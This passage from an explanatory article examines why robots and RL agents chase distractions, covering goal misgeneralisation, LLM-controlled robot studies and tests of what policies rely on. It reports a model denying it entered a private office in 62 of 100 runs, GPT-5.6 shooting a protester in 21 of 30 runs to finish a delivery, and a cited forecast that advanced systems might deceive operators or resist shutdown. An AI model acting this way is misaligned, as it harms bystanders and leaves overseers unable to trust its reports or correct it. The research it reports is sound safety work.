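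SGCRL has no separate novelty reward. It receives a goal and learns an internal representation of each place, then heads for places whose representation resembles the goal's. Places it visits without finding the goal gradually lose that resemblance, so the agent moves on. The method requires a known goal, and resemblance is itself a proxy. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of floor the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured to it, even on runs that ended at the real goal.

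### Distractions that the agent can trigger

The noise in that maze was outside the agent's control, so the comparison doesn't cover the remote-control problem. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) tested that problem in five simulated tasks. In two grid worlds, a "drop" command that was useless for the task gave the floor new random colours. In a third grid world, the same command recoloured an orb. A four-legged robot in a maze could change the wall colours with one of its movements, and a robot arm changed its own colours whenever it pressed the middle button of a puzzle. The agents received no task reward, so the tests measured exploration alone.

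Their method, *Conditional Information Gain* (CIG), trains five networks on the same data from different random starting weights. On a new path the networks disagree about what comes next, because none of them has learned it. With enough data on a coin toss, they should all settle on 0.5, so their disagreement vanishes even though each still has an error of 0.25. An earlier method, Plan2Explore, already rewards such disagreement. CIG also plans 15 steps ahead and reduces the reward for steps that would only repeat what earlier steps in the plan had covered:

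reward = log(disagreement + noise allowance − overlap with earlier steps).

In all three grid worlds, RND and four other methods dropped to almost no successes once the distraction was available. Only CIG and Plan2Explore kept finding the goals, and CIG found them more often. In the maze, CIG retained nearly all of its coverage, while RND stalled near the start. In the button puzzle, however, the changing colours did RND little harm and a combination of two older methods beat CIG, which Joseph and colleagues can't fully explain. In one grid world without distractions, another method had about twice as many successes as CIG.

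They describe CIG and Plan2Explore as immune to the distraction by design. That seems too strong, because disagreement disappears only after the networks have settled on the same prediction. Plan2Explore covered less of the maze when the walls changed colour. Le and colleagues also tested a disagreement reward in the experiment with static on demand, and the agent that received it did no better than the agent with no novelty reward.

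### Physical robots

All the experiments with televisions and other random distractions took place in simulation, and no published work seems to demonstrate the problem on a physical robot. Novelty rewards have worked on real robots, but in tests without such distractions. In *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), a Baxter robot spent far more time grasping objects with a curiosity-trained policy than with a random one, because contact with objects is hard to predict. Oudeyer's *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a humanoid robot that chose its own goals according to its learning progress and discovered within a few hours how to move a toy crane and a ball with joysticks.

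*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* notes that a robot's motors are noisy, so its hand doesn't go exactly where the program sends it. A guide robot with a loose joint could therefore earn reward for prediction errors by waving its own arm, even if nothing around it were unpredictable.

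## Whether a distracted machine has the wrong goal or poor perception

A robot rewarded for novelty gets reward for watching a butterfly. But a guide robot that earns points only for staying with its visitor may also follow a butterfly, for one of two reasons. Either it has learned to pursue something other than visitors, such as orange things, and does so well, or it has learned to pursue visitors but is bad at recognising them.

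Suppose the visitor and a butterfly set off in different directions, and the robot tells them apart correctly with probability *q*. A robot that pursues visitors then follows the butterfly with probability 1 − *q*, while one that pursues butterflies follows it with probability *q*.

| Chance of telling them apart (*q*) | Visitor-pursuer follows the butterfly | Butterfly-pursuer follows the butterfly |
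|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

When perception is no better than chance, the two robots behave identically. A better camera nearly fixes the robot that pursues visitors but makes the one that pursues butterflies worse, because that robot needs different training.

The explanation also affects how much harm to expect. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal, from *capability generalisation failure*, where a system no longer does anything sensible in new conditions. Poor perception is one possible cause of the latter. They argue that goal misgeneralisation might be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents. They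 add that very advanced systems might deceive their operators or resist being switched off, but this is a forecast, since their evidence comes from small agents in simple video games. Accidents may still be serious when the machine is a household robot.

### Correct rewards and wrong goals

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation in agents trained by reinforcement learning. They rewarded each agent for the intended task during training, then changed the game.

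In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else gives points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places that the agent could reach, the agent generally avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

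This reward was correct because agents received it for getting the coin, not for reaching the end. An agent that missed the coin got no reward, so it wasn't exploiting the reward, unlike the arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments that spun to get a high score.

The training levels already varied in layout and obstacles, which taught the agent to run and jump in unfamiliar levels. But the coin was always at the end, so this variety could not teach the agent to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent did far better at collecting it in the test. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin must have had some influence on them.

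In a second game, a mouse looked for cheese in a maze. It was rewarded for reaching the cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The mouse continued to rely on location until that region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked.

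Another version of the maze separated colour from shape. The agent earned its reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a random place each time. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. (In an earlier version, from 2021, they trained the agent on a yellow gem, and it almost always preferred a yellow star to a red gem.)

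It is less clear that the agent made a mistake here. Training correctly rewarded it for yellow lines but never included a red line or a yellow gem, so it didn't determine which of the two the agent should choose. Langosco and colleagues therefore call this goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted lines rather than gems.

In the last game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each opening used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with three keys and six chests, for example, every key can open a chest, so the agent's main task is finding keys. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. With six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless, but the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. This detour lowered its score because the training procedure gives less weight to later rewards.

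The top right corner of the screen also displays the keys the agent is carrying. The agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to collect those too, leaving chests unopened. This is about as close as the experiments come to a robot chasing a butterfly. The agent had the wrong goal, because it pursued keys instead of opening chests, and it also had poor perception, because it treated a picture of a key as a key it could pick up.

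Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such a substitute when it is simpler than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. They suggest more frequent feedback as one reason for the key-collecting. But they designed the games to make a substitute available, so their results don't show how often an agent with a correct reward will learn the wrong goal.

### Two substitutes for one coin

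A further experiment makes it doubtful that the CoinRun agent even "wanted" to reach the end of the level. The training method used an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect from the current position. The critic's estimates help train the actor but don't directly determine its moves.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. If the actor had been aiming for the position the critic rated highest, it would have stopped just before the wall or gone back to it. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

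The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "reach the wall". Neither had learned to value the coin, although coins were the only source of reward in training. Anyone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

### A robot with no goal at all

Perhaps "goal" is the wrong word for a rule like "move right". Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) argues this using an imaginary robot with a camera and a laser. The robot rolls forward, scans the scene, and fires at any area where the blue in the image exceeds a threshold. Someone watching would conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

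If a grey projector produced a blue hologram, a robot that aimed to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector. Alexander's robot fires at the hologram every time, without effect. If a lens over its camera makes yellow look blue, it starts shooting yellow things and does nothing to prevent or correct the error. He adds that giving it human-level intelligence in a side module would change nothing, because the program that fires the laser would still be the same. The goal of reducing blue belonged to whoever built the robot, and Alexander concludes that the robot itself is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

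On this view, a guide robot that steers towards orange has no designs on butterflies. It has a reaction, which butterflies happen to trigger.

Wei Dai objected in the comments that a robot with a goal could behave exactly the same way. Suppose the robot represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and chooses actions to reduce the number of blue cells. It would also fire at the hologram, because its model of the world does not include projectors. The behaviour could therefore come from a reaction without a goal, or from a goal combined with a poor understanding of the surroundings.

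Another commenter suggested that a system has a goal if its choices depend on what those choices would bring about. In the garden, an experimenter could test this by putting a glass screen between the robot and the butterfly, with an open gate to one side. A robot that only steers towards orange would press against the glass, while one that aims to reach the butterfly would go round through the gate. But if the robot didn't go round, that would be weak evidence that it lacks this goal, since it might not have noticed the glass or the gate.

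The CoinRun result is fairly weak evidence of a goal by this standard. The rule "keep right and jump over whatever is in the way" accounts for most of what the agent did, including running through the wall. The mouse's behaviour is harder to explain as a reaction. Each maze was new, so the mouse couldn't replay a memorised route, and always moving up or right would soon have led it into a dead end.

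Langosco and colleagues use a formal test for the difference. Write τ for the path that a system takes. The test compares two probabilities:

*p*(τ as an agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*)·η(*R*),

*p*(τ as a device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*)·η(*d*).

The first formula sums over possible goals *R*, and the second sums over fixed rules of behaviour *d*, which need not serve any goal. η is the plausibility of each goal or rule before anyone has seen the path. If the system earns little of the intended reward and its paths are on average more probable under the first formula, its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation.

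The test used a small grid where each accessible square was a possible goal. In the table, a smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable path.

| Behaviour in the new conditions | −log *p*, as an agent | −log *p*, as a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
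| Has memorised one route and gets stuck elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

Going to the wrong place counts as goal-directed as clearly as going to the right one. The blue robot, however, would probably count as a device. Its program is short, whereas a goal that fits all its behaviour would need awkward exceptions for holograms and lenses, and a sensible η would make such a goal implausible. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing η is hard and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments. The test is therefore more useful for clarifying the question than for classifying a real robot.

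Whether a robot has a wrong goal or a wrong reaction matters more for how dangerous it is than for how to fix it, because a better camera alone wouldn't correct either one. A capable robot with a goal might try to stop someone from putting a lens over its camera, while a robot that only reacts to blue won't.

### When a language model controls the robot

Those agents learned everything from one game. Robots can now also run on general-purpose models such as Claude, which receive their task as an instruction and have learned a great deal about knives and toddlers before they control a robot. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Anthropic researchers ask whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. With a robot, a third possibility is that the model misunderstands the scene but would otherwise choose well.

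*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. Each scenario was presented both as a hypothetical in text and as a simulation in which the model controlled a robot.

In the text versions, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. They did much worse with the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, despite knowing or suspecting that it had.

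Bhamidipaty and colleagues explain that the models were less safe because they often failed to understand their environment. They also warn that the failure rates, including the 30 in 100, don't reflect what would happen in the real world, because they designed the experiments to bring out failures. The comparison with text is more informative, and they conclude from it that text-only tests can substantially overestimate how safe a model will be in a robot.

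Their explanation fits the knife case. If Haiku 5.5 had a harmful goal, that goal should have appeared at least sometimes in the text versions too. But a written scenario both gives the model accurate perception and spares it from controlling a robot step by step. While controlling one, it could lose track of what it is carrying or who is nearby. A cleaner comparison would keep the robot and add an accurate written description of the scene to the camera images.

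Poor perception explains the office case less well. It could lead a robot into the wrong room, but it can't explain why a model that knows where it has been denies it. The figure of 62 includes both runs in which the model knew and runs in which it only suspected, and answering confidently while unsure is a lesser fault than lying. Either way, better cameras alone would not make the model admit what it already knew.

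According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), a team from Penn, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford shares the general concern, arguing that efforts to align AI with human values fall dangerously short in robots.

*Butter-Bench* (2025), an older benchmark, also found a gap between what language models know and what they can do with a robot. The company Andon Labs put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner and tested them on the parts of a butter delivery. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble with social understanding and with planning movements in several steps. Such scores are weak evidence about goals, since a robot that can't find its way will fail whatever it is trying to do.

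Models have become better at some of this. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid. All nine earned full marks for getting around packages in a warehouse without moving them, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. In a separate experiment, seven of the models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile, but their persistent trouble with grasping is enough to explain the breakage.

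Faults in the controls can also be mistaken for faults in the model. Laurente-Ticong reports a physical experiment in which GPT-6 Astra or a closely related model had to stand three bottles upright with robotic arms.

(The article calls the model simply Astra.) It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software, and in all 10 with new software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once.

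A robot can also keep the right goal and pursue it by terrible means. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, gave models a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance, then carried on with the delivery. The protester hadn't distracted it from its task, and better perception probably wouldn't have prevented the shootings. Three of the models never shot anyone.

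### A working criterion

If a machine competently pursues something irrelevant, and continues even when it perceives the scene better, the likely cause is a wrong goal, or at least a wrong reaction. If better perception stops the behaviour, the goal was probably fine.

Competence alone doesn't show whether a distracted machine has the wrong goal or poor perception. The football camera at Inverness followed the linesman's head capably, but it would have returned to the ball if it could have told the two apart, so its problem was poor perception.

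The mouse that went to the corner of the maze is more likely to have had the wrong goal, because it found its way through unfamiliar mazes and the cheese was always in the picture. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the corresponding error by moving the coin in a few training levels, without improving the images. But they also say that an agent trained on a coin in a fixed position "might not recognize the coin" elsewhere. A network that never needed to look for the coin may not have learned to see it. That would also be a defect of perception, but fixing it would require different training rather than a better camera.

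In the case of the toddler and the knife, the criterion favours poor understanding of the scene, because the models nearly always behaved well when given the same situations as text. This conclusion is provisional, since the models also didn't have to control the robot in the text versions.

In other cases the criterion gives no clear answer. An agent that reaches for the keys in its own inventory display has both a wrong goal and poor perception. Better perception would stop it reaching for the display, but it would still collect surplus keys. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, the policy π0.5 had information about the moved groceries, but this information often did not control its arm. That is not poor perception, and it is not clearly a wrong goal either.

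Very clumsy robots are also hard to judge. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes tests in which the company Robocurve asked models to do dangerous things with a pair of real robot arms, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted, while MolmoAct2, a model from the research institute Ai2, completed only 6 of 71. Robocurve attributes MolmoAct2's low figure to lack of capability, not to safety. If a robot that clumsy were sent to a visitor and knocked over a vase of flowers on the way, nobody could tell from the accident whether it had been heading for the visitor or the flowers.

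## How to test which features a system relies on

If a robot knocks over a vase of flowers on its way to a visitor, an engineer can look inside its network for the parts of the image that influenced the output, or she can move the vase and run the robot again. Looking inside is often quicker and can suggest possible causes. But to show that the flowers caused the movement, she has to change something and see whether the robot's behaviour changes too.

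### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* colours each part of an image by its estimated importance to a network's output. The gradient version takes the network's score for an action, such as turning left, and computes how fast that score would change if one pixel changed slightly. The saliency of pixel *i* is

*S*ᵢ = |∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ|,

where *x* is the image and *f* is the score. Other versions blur a patch or cover an object and measure how much the output changes.

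A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the guide robot's score for turning left is twice the butterfly's contrast with the background, up to a maximum of 1. At a contrast of 0.8, the score is 1 and would stay at 1 if the butterfly were slightly fainter. The gradient is therefore zero and the map shows nothing at the butterfly, although removing the butterfly would cut the score to zero. Conversely, a region can have a large gradient even if no realistic change there would change which action the robot chooses.

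In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested whether saliency maps explain what trained game-playing agents do. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence, and found that only three of the claims had any further experimental support. They then checked some typical explanations by editing the state of two Atari games.

In Breakout, saliency maps often highlight a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for gaps. If so, the highlight should move with the gap. When researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight faded in one direction and grew stronger in the other, so its strength depended on the gap's position. This undermines the map as evidence of aiming but doesn't rule aiming out, because the researchers measured the highlight and not where the ball went.

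Saliency maps for an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes lowered the agent's reward by different amounts but barely changed the highlighting. The maps were right that the score mattered, but they showed very little about how much, since the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.041 and 0.274.

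A map can also look reasonable while the agent relies on something else. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a strong Pong agent whose map showed little besides the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball", and attributes this to the game's predictability. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues trained another Pong agent whose maps seemed sensible. When they hid the opponent's paddle, the agent could no longer catch the ball. The opponent always follows the ball, so the agent had apparently been using the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height.

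Saliency maps work better when somebody already suspects the right cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted cues in classifiers' training images, such as a hospital's tag on hand X-rays of children before puberty. They checked whether a classifier relied on the tag by adding it to X-rays that the classifier had put in other classes. They counted the classifier as dependent on the tag if it then moved more than 85% of those X-rays to the before-puberty class.

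The maps could confirm a visible cue that the researchers already knew about. They did worse when the cue was a blurred background, and sometimes pointed to a cue that the classifier didn't use. In a study with 200 people, those who hadn't been warned about a possible cue couldn't detect the problem with any of the three explanation methods tested. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some methods may reveal unknown cues. Both papers concern image classifiers, but an engineer with a misbehaving robot usually doesn't know the cue in advance either.

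### Maps of attention weights

Attention weights come from the network's own computation, so a map of them may seem more trustworthy. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, used them in a network that steers a car. The network divides the camera image into 200 locations and gives each one a raw score *e*ᵢ. It then turns the scores into weights:

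αᵢ = exp(*e*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*e*ⱼ).

The weights add up to 1, and each one scales the information that its location passes on to the rest of the network.

A network may highlight part of an image and still discard it at a later stage. Kim and Canny give the example of bushes growing where road signs often stand, which the network has to pass on before it can determine that they aren't signs. The researchers therefore blanked out each highlighted region in turn, found that some had no effect on the output, and kept only those that did.

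Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, use three measures to compare attention weights with the position of a target. They average the weights that the network's action tokens give to each patch of the image, then calculate:

- *mass*, the share of all the weight that falls on the target;
- *overlap*, the number of patches that are both in the target and in the top tenth by weight, divided by the number that are in either;
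- *hit*, which is 1 if the patch with the largest weight is in the target and 0 if not.

In an invented example, an image from the guide robot's camera is divided into 20 patches, each with a weight. The butterfly fills one patch, which has a weight of 55 per cent, and the visitor fills four, which have weights of 12, 8, 6 and 4 per cent.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | **55** | 1 | 12 | 8 |
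| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The visitor's mass is 12 + 8 + 6 + 4 = 30%. The top tenth consists of two patches, the butterfly's at 55% and the visitor's at 12%. One of these is in the visitor's region, and the top tenth and the region together contain five patches, so the overlap is 1/5 = 0.2. The hit is 0. For the butterfly, the mass is 55%, the overlap is 1/2 and the hit is 1.

The overlap depends heavily on size. Even if both top patches were on the visitor, it would be only 2/4, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean the weights are in the wrong place.

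Shi and colleagues compared these measures with the behaviour of two VLAs on ten long simulated tasks. To test behaviour, they used the background colour to paint over the target or the robot's arm in the camera images.

| | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on robot or target | 59% | 63% |
| Hit on robot or target | 96% | 63% |
| Overlap with target alone | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Success with nothing hidden | 54% | 75% |
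| Success with target hidden | 5% | 0% |
| Success with robot hidden | 0% | 3% |

The hit rates suggest a large difference between the models, but both needed the target to be visible. The mass and hit figures also count the robot's arm, so a network that put all its weight on the gripper would get a perfect score.

The weights followed the course of a task, moving from a stove to a coffee pot as the robot finished with one and turned to the other. But the policies didn't necessarily follow the details of an instruction. The success rate fell from 75% to 30% when the researchers replaced "moka pot" with "frypan" in that task's instruction, and rose from 55% to 60% when they replaced tomato sauce with ketchup in another. Shi and colleagues conclude that the policies often stayed biased towards the original task, though the success rates alone don't show which object the arm reached for.

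When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route from the instruction to π0.5's actions, the arm reached moved objects more often, but the action tokens' attention weights on those objects hardly changed.

Attention maps can also be hard to compare by eye. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-View Unified Camera Fields*, scale the colours of each map separately, so a brighter patch in one map doesn't necessarily mean a larger weight than a dimmer patch in another. They acknowledge this limit and sensibly treat the maps as a complement to tests of behaviour.

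### Changing one thing in the scene

To test whether a policy ignores irrelevant features, an experimenter can change *v*, the irrelevant part of the scene, while keeping the relevant part *u* fixed. The kind of change determines what she can learn:

| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Remove the flower | Whether its presence affects the robot |
| Move the flower | Whether the robot goes with it |
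| Recolour the flower | Whether its colour matters, or something else about it |
| Swap the flower and the visitor | Whether the robot goes to an object or to its old place |

How a tester removes a feature also matters. When Shi and colleagues painted over π0.5's gripper in the background colour, average success across four groups of tasks fell by 53 points, compared with only 7 when they painted it black, which left an outline. A robot may also fail just because the edited picture looks strange. Delfosse and colleagues' work includes a version of Pong in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This breaks the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball without leaving a gap in the picture.

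Atrey and colleagues warn about *fat-hand* interventions, which accidentally change something else that matters. For example, moving the visitor behind a hedge changes her position but also hides her legs. In a real garden, moving a flowerpot is safer than editing the image, as long as nobody adds another conspicuous object, such as a trolley, to the scene.

### Blocking a route inside the network

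Interventions inside a network can show how a feature reaches the action. Shi and colleagues set chosen attention weights to zero while leaving the images and instruction unchanged. In a separate set of runs on the long tasks, π0.5 succeeded 93.5% of the time. When its action tokens were blocked from attending to any of the text, its success rate fell to 39%, so it appears to rely strongly on the instruction.

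But blocking only the words of the instruction still left success at 86%. Blocking only two formatting marks, a start marker and a line break, reduced it to 57.5%. These narrower tests revealed that much of the apparent reliance on language was reliance on formatting marks.

Shi and colleagues describe this as a test of whether a route is necessary under a particular intervention. Even if cutting a route doesn't hurt the robot's performance, the robot may still use that route at times, since another route may supply the same answer, as with the groceries in their familiar places.

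### A test for the guide robot

Suppose the visitor always waited at spot A, beside a pot of tulips, during training. The robot may have learned to join the visitor, go to the tulips or return to A. The staff mark two more spots, B and C, at the same distance from the robot's starting point and well apart from each other. No training tour should have gone to B or C, because the robot could then be repeating a remembered movement when it goes there too.

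The table shows where a robot that relied on only one cue would go.

| Condition | Visitor at | Tulips at | Relies on visitor | Relies on tulips | Relies on remembered place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A | A | A | A | A |
| Tulips moved | A | B | A | B | A |
| Visitor moved | B | A | B | A | A |
| All apart | B | C | B | C | A |
| Tulips removed | B | none | B | no spot | A |
| Visitor removed | none | B | no spot | B | A |

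The familiar condition only checks that the robot can do the job. Moving the tulips shows whether the robot relies on them, but it can't distinguish reliance on the visitor from reliance on the place. The all-apart condition distinguishes all three kinds of reliance. The removals are needed because a real robot may combine cues, or use one only when another is missing.

The staff run each condition 120 times, swapping B and C in half of the trials with a moved object. They randomize the order of the conditions so that the afternoon light doesn't always coincide with the same one, and they use several visitors in different coats. At a minute per trial, the 720 trials take 12 hours. An overhead camera records the first spot that the robot comes within a metre of. It also records the robot's whole path, because a robot that steers by an average of two bearings may pass between the spots.

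Here is an invented result for two of the conditions:

| First spot reached | All apart | Tulips removed |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 48 | 96 |
| Tulips | 54 | – |
| Remembered place | 12 | 18 |
| None | 6 | 6 |

Removing the tulips raises the share of trials in which the robot goes to the visitor from 40% to 80%. The 95% interval for this increase is about 11 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The robot can evidently find the visitor, but it often goes to the tulips instead, and it also has a weaker tendency to return to A. To find out which feature of the tulips the robot responds to, the staff can repeat the all-apart condition with white tulips, and then with a red ball in the same pot.

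With 120 trials, the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 9 percentage points. Detecting rare failures takes far more trials. A robot that never goes to the tulips in 120 trials might still do so up to 2.5% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower that limit to 0.1%. The results also apply only to the policy tested, since another training run might produce a policy that relies on a different cue.

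### Which outcomes to count

Suppose that on ordinary days 95% of visitors wait beside the tulips at A. A robot that relies entirely on the tulips succeeds on 95% of tours. Another robot always heads for the visitor, but its bad motor breaks down on 8% of tours, so it succeeds on 92%. An engineer who compares success rates will choose the robot that follows tulips.

Success rates also treat a robot that stalls and one that steers into a flowerbed as equal failures. They can rise along with wrong-object failures, as they did in the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues. Counting only wrong-object failures leaves out successful attempts in which the robot also handled the wrong object. In the drawer experiments, training on Robometer's scores raised the share of all attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 15.7 percentage points, nearly 5 points more than it raised wrong-object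 failures.

For the guide robot, the staff should therefore give each trial with a visitor one of five labels:

- joined the visitor directly;
- joined the visitor after a detour;
- went to the tulips and never joined the visitor;
- went to the remembered place and never joined the visitor;
- reached none of these.

They should also count every trip to the tulips, however the trial ended. When there is no visitor, the robot should stay put, but a robot with a broken motor would do the same. The staff can use the familiar condition, where the robot should move, to estimate how often a fault keeps it in place.

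## How to direct a robot's vision to what matters

Once tests have shown that the guide robot can find its visitor but often goes to the tulips instead, the staff have to change what it relies on. More varied demonstrations would help, but they take time to collect. More directly, people can point out what matters during training, or a program can infer it from the policy's errors. Other methods edit the camera image, or the signals inside the network, while the robot is working. In each case, a person or program still has to decide what is relevant, and that decision can be wrong.

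### Recording where people look

People who drive a car or play a video game mostly look at things that affect their next move. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used people's gaze as extra information that they provide without extra effort. They mounted an eye tracker under a monitor and recorded people's gaze during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of driving in the CARLA simulator.

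For each image, their program builds a mask that is bright where the player looked and dark elsewhere. The mask also includes gaze points from earlier and later frames, with less weight. In the Atari games, a point one frame away counts 0.7 times as much as the current one, and a point two frames away 0.49 times. Training then minimises

imitation error + λ·(difference between the activity map and the gaze mask),

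where the activity map records how strongly the network's last image-processing layer responds at each place, and λ sets how much the gaze counts. The finished policy runs without an eye tracker.

This method raised scores by an average of 27.1% over plain behavioural cloning in 15 games with the previous action printed on the screen. OREO, which hides whole objects at random during training, raised them by 11.3%. On the unmodified games, each method raised scores by 13.0%, and combining them raised scores by 21.9%. In the CARLA driving simulator, the driving score rose by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% under new combinations of weather and lighting, but the researchers trained only one policy per method there.

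The main drawback is that the demonstrator's gaze must be recorded. In two games, the policies still did reasonably well when only 20% of the data included gaze, but eye tracking is harder when the demonstrator is moving about in a real room. Gaze is also an imperfect proxy for relevance, since a gardener who glances at a butterfly marks it as important. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded sessions in which the player was distracted, so their gaze data was cleaner than data from an ordinary workplace would be. They add that the method isn't designed for policies that copy their own past actions. It could handle the printed number because players had no reason to look at that part of the screen.

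### Marking and naming what matters

A teacher can also tell the robot what matters. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot arm that learns to pick up a coffee cup. If a bowl stands beside the cup in every demonstration, the arm may learn to reach for the cup or for a spot beside the bowl. Both rules fit the demonstrations, but an arm that relies on the bowl can't make coffee once the bowl is gone.

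Their method works as follows:

1. The teacher sticks small printed markers, whose positions a camera can read, on objects such as the cup and the coffee machine.
2. During the demonstration she also says what she is doing, for example "pick up the cup". A vision model finds the objects she names and draws a box around each.
3. The program blacks out everything outside the boxes and trains a policy on what remains. Part of the network's internal description of the scene has to reproduce the markers' positions.
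4. Another network learns to produce the same description from the complete image, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor speech.

In one simulated task, 120 demonstrations showed a red block on the left or right of a table. When the block was placed in the middle, an arm trained with CIVIL almost always picked it up, while every rival method succeeded less than 20% of the time. However, CIVIL also trained on extra images of randomly arranged scenes, with the block's position labelled but no demonstrated movement, so some of its advantage probably came from having seen the block in more places.

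Using markers and speech took people little extra time. Ten volunteers, eight of whom had interacted with robots before, each taught a real arm for five minutes with both and for five minutes with neither. They managed about 9 demonstrations with the extra steps and 11 without. Dai and colleagues then trained each method on seven minutes' worth of the pooled demonstrations. The arm brought the cup to the coffee machine in more than 77% of tests with CIVIL and about 40% with plain behavioural cloning. It failed to pick up the cup in 15% of tests with CIVIL and 48% with behavioural cloning, although the cup always started in the same position. The markers therefore seem to have made the arm more precise as well as less affected by clutter.

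A teacher may forget something essential or name something irrelevant, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. If the gardener names the visitor and the path but not the steps, the program blacks out the steps, and the robot learns from images that don't show them.

### Training on separate objects

*Object-centred training* gives the policy a separate description of each important object, so it doesn't have to find the objects in the whole picture. Dai and colleagues compared CIVIL with one such method, Task-VIOLA, in which a person marks the relevant objects and a vision model tracks them while the robot works. On a physical arm, Task-VIOLA succeeded in less than 15% of tests in each of four tasks, even though it received the outline of the right object.

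The researchers suggest two reasons for Task-VIOLA's failures. It also received a description of the whole image, so irrelevant details could still influence it. And the vision model often lost track of an object when the gripper touched it, just when the arm needed the object's position. The researchers had adapted this rival method to work without a depth camera, so its results don't rule out object-centred training in general, but they do show that it can fail if the robot depends on perfect object detection throughout a task.

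### Blurring the image to find out what the policy uses

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, don't ask people what matters. They first train π0.5, the policy from the grocery experiments, on 200 demonstrations of a task. Their program then blurs a small block of the image and measures how much worse the policy predicts the demonstrated movement:

relevance = error with the block blurred − error with the original image.

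The program also masks whole camera views to measure which of the robot's three cameras matters most at that moment. Checking every block would be slow, so the program samples two blocks per view at each training step, and a small network learns to predict the relevance of the rest. A final round of training penalizes π0.5 when its attention weights differ from the predicted relevance.

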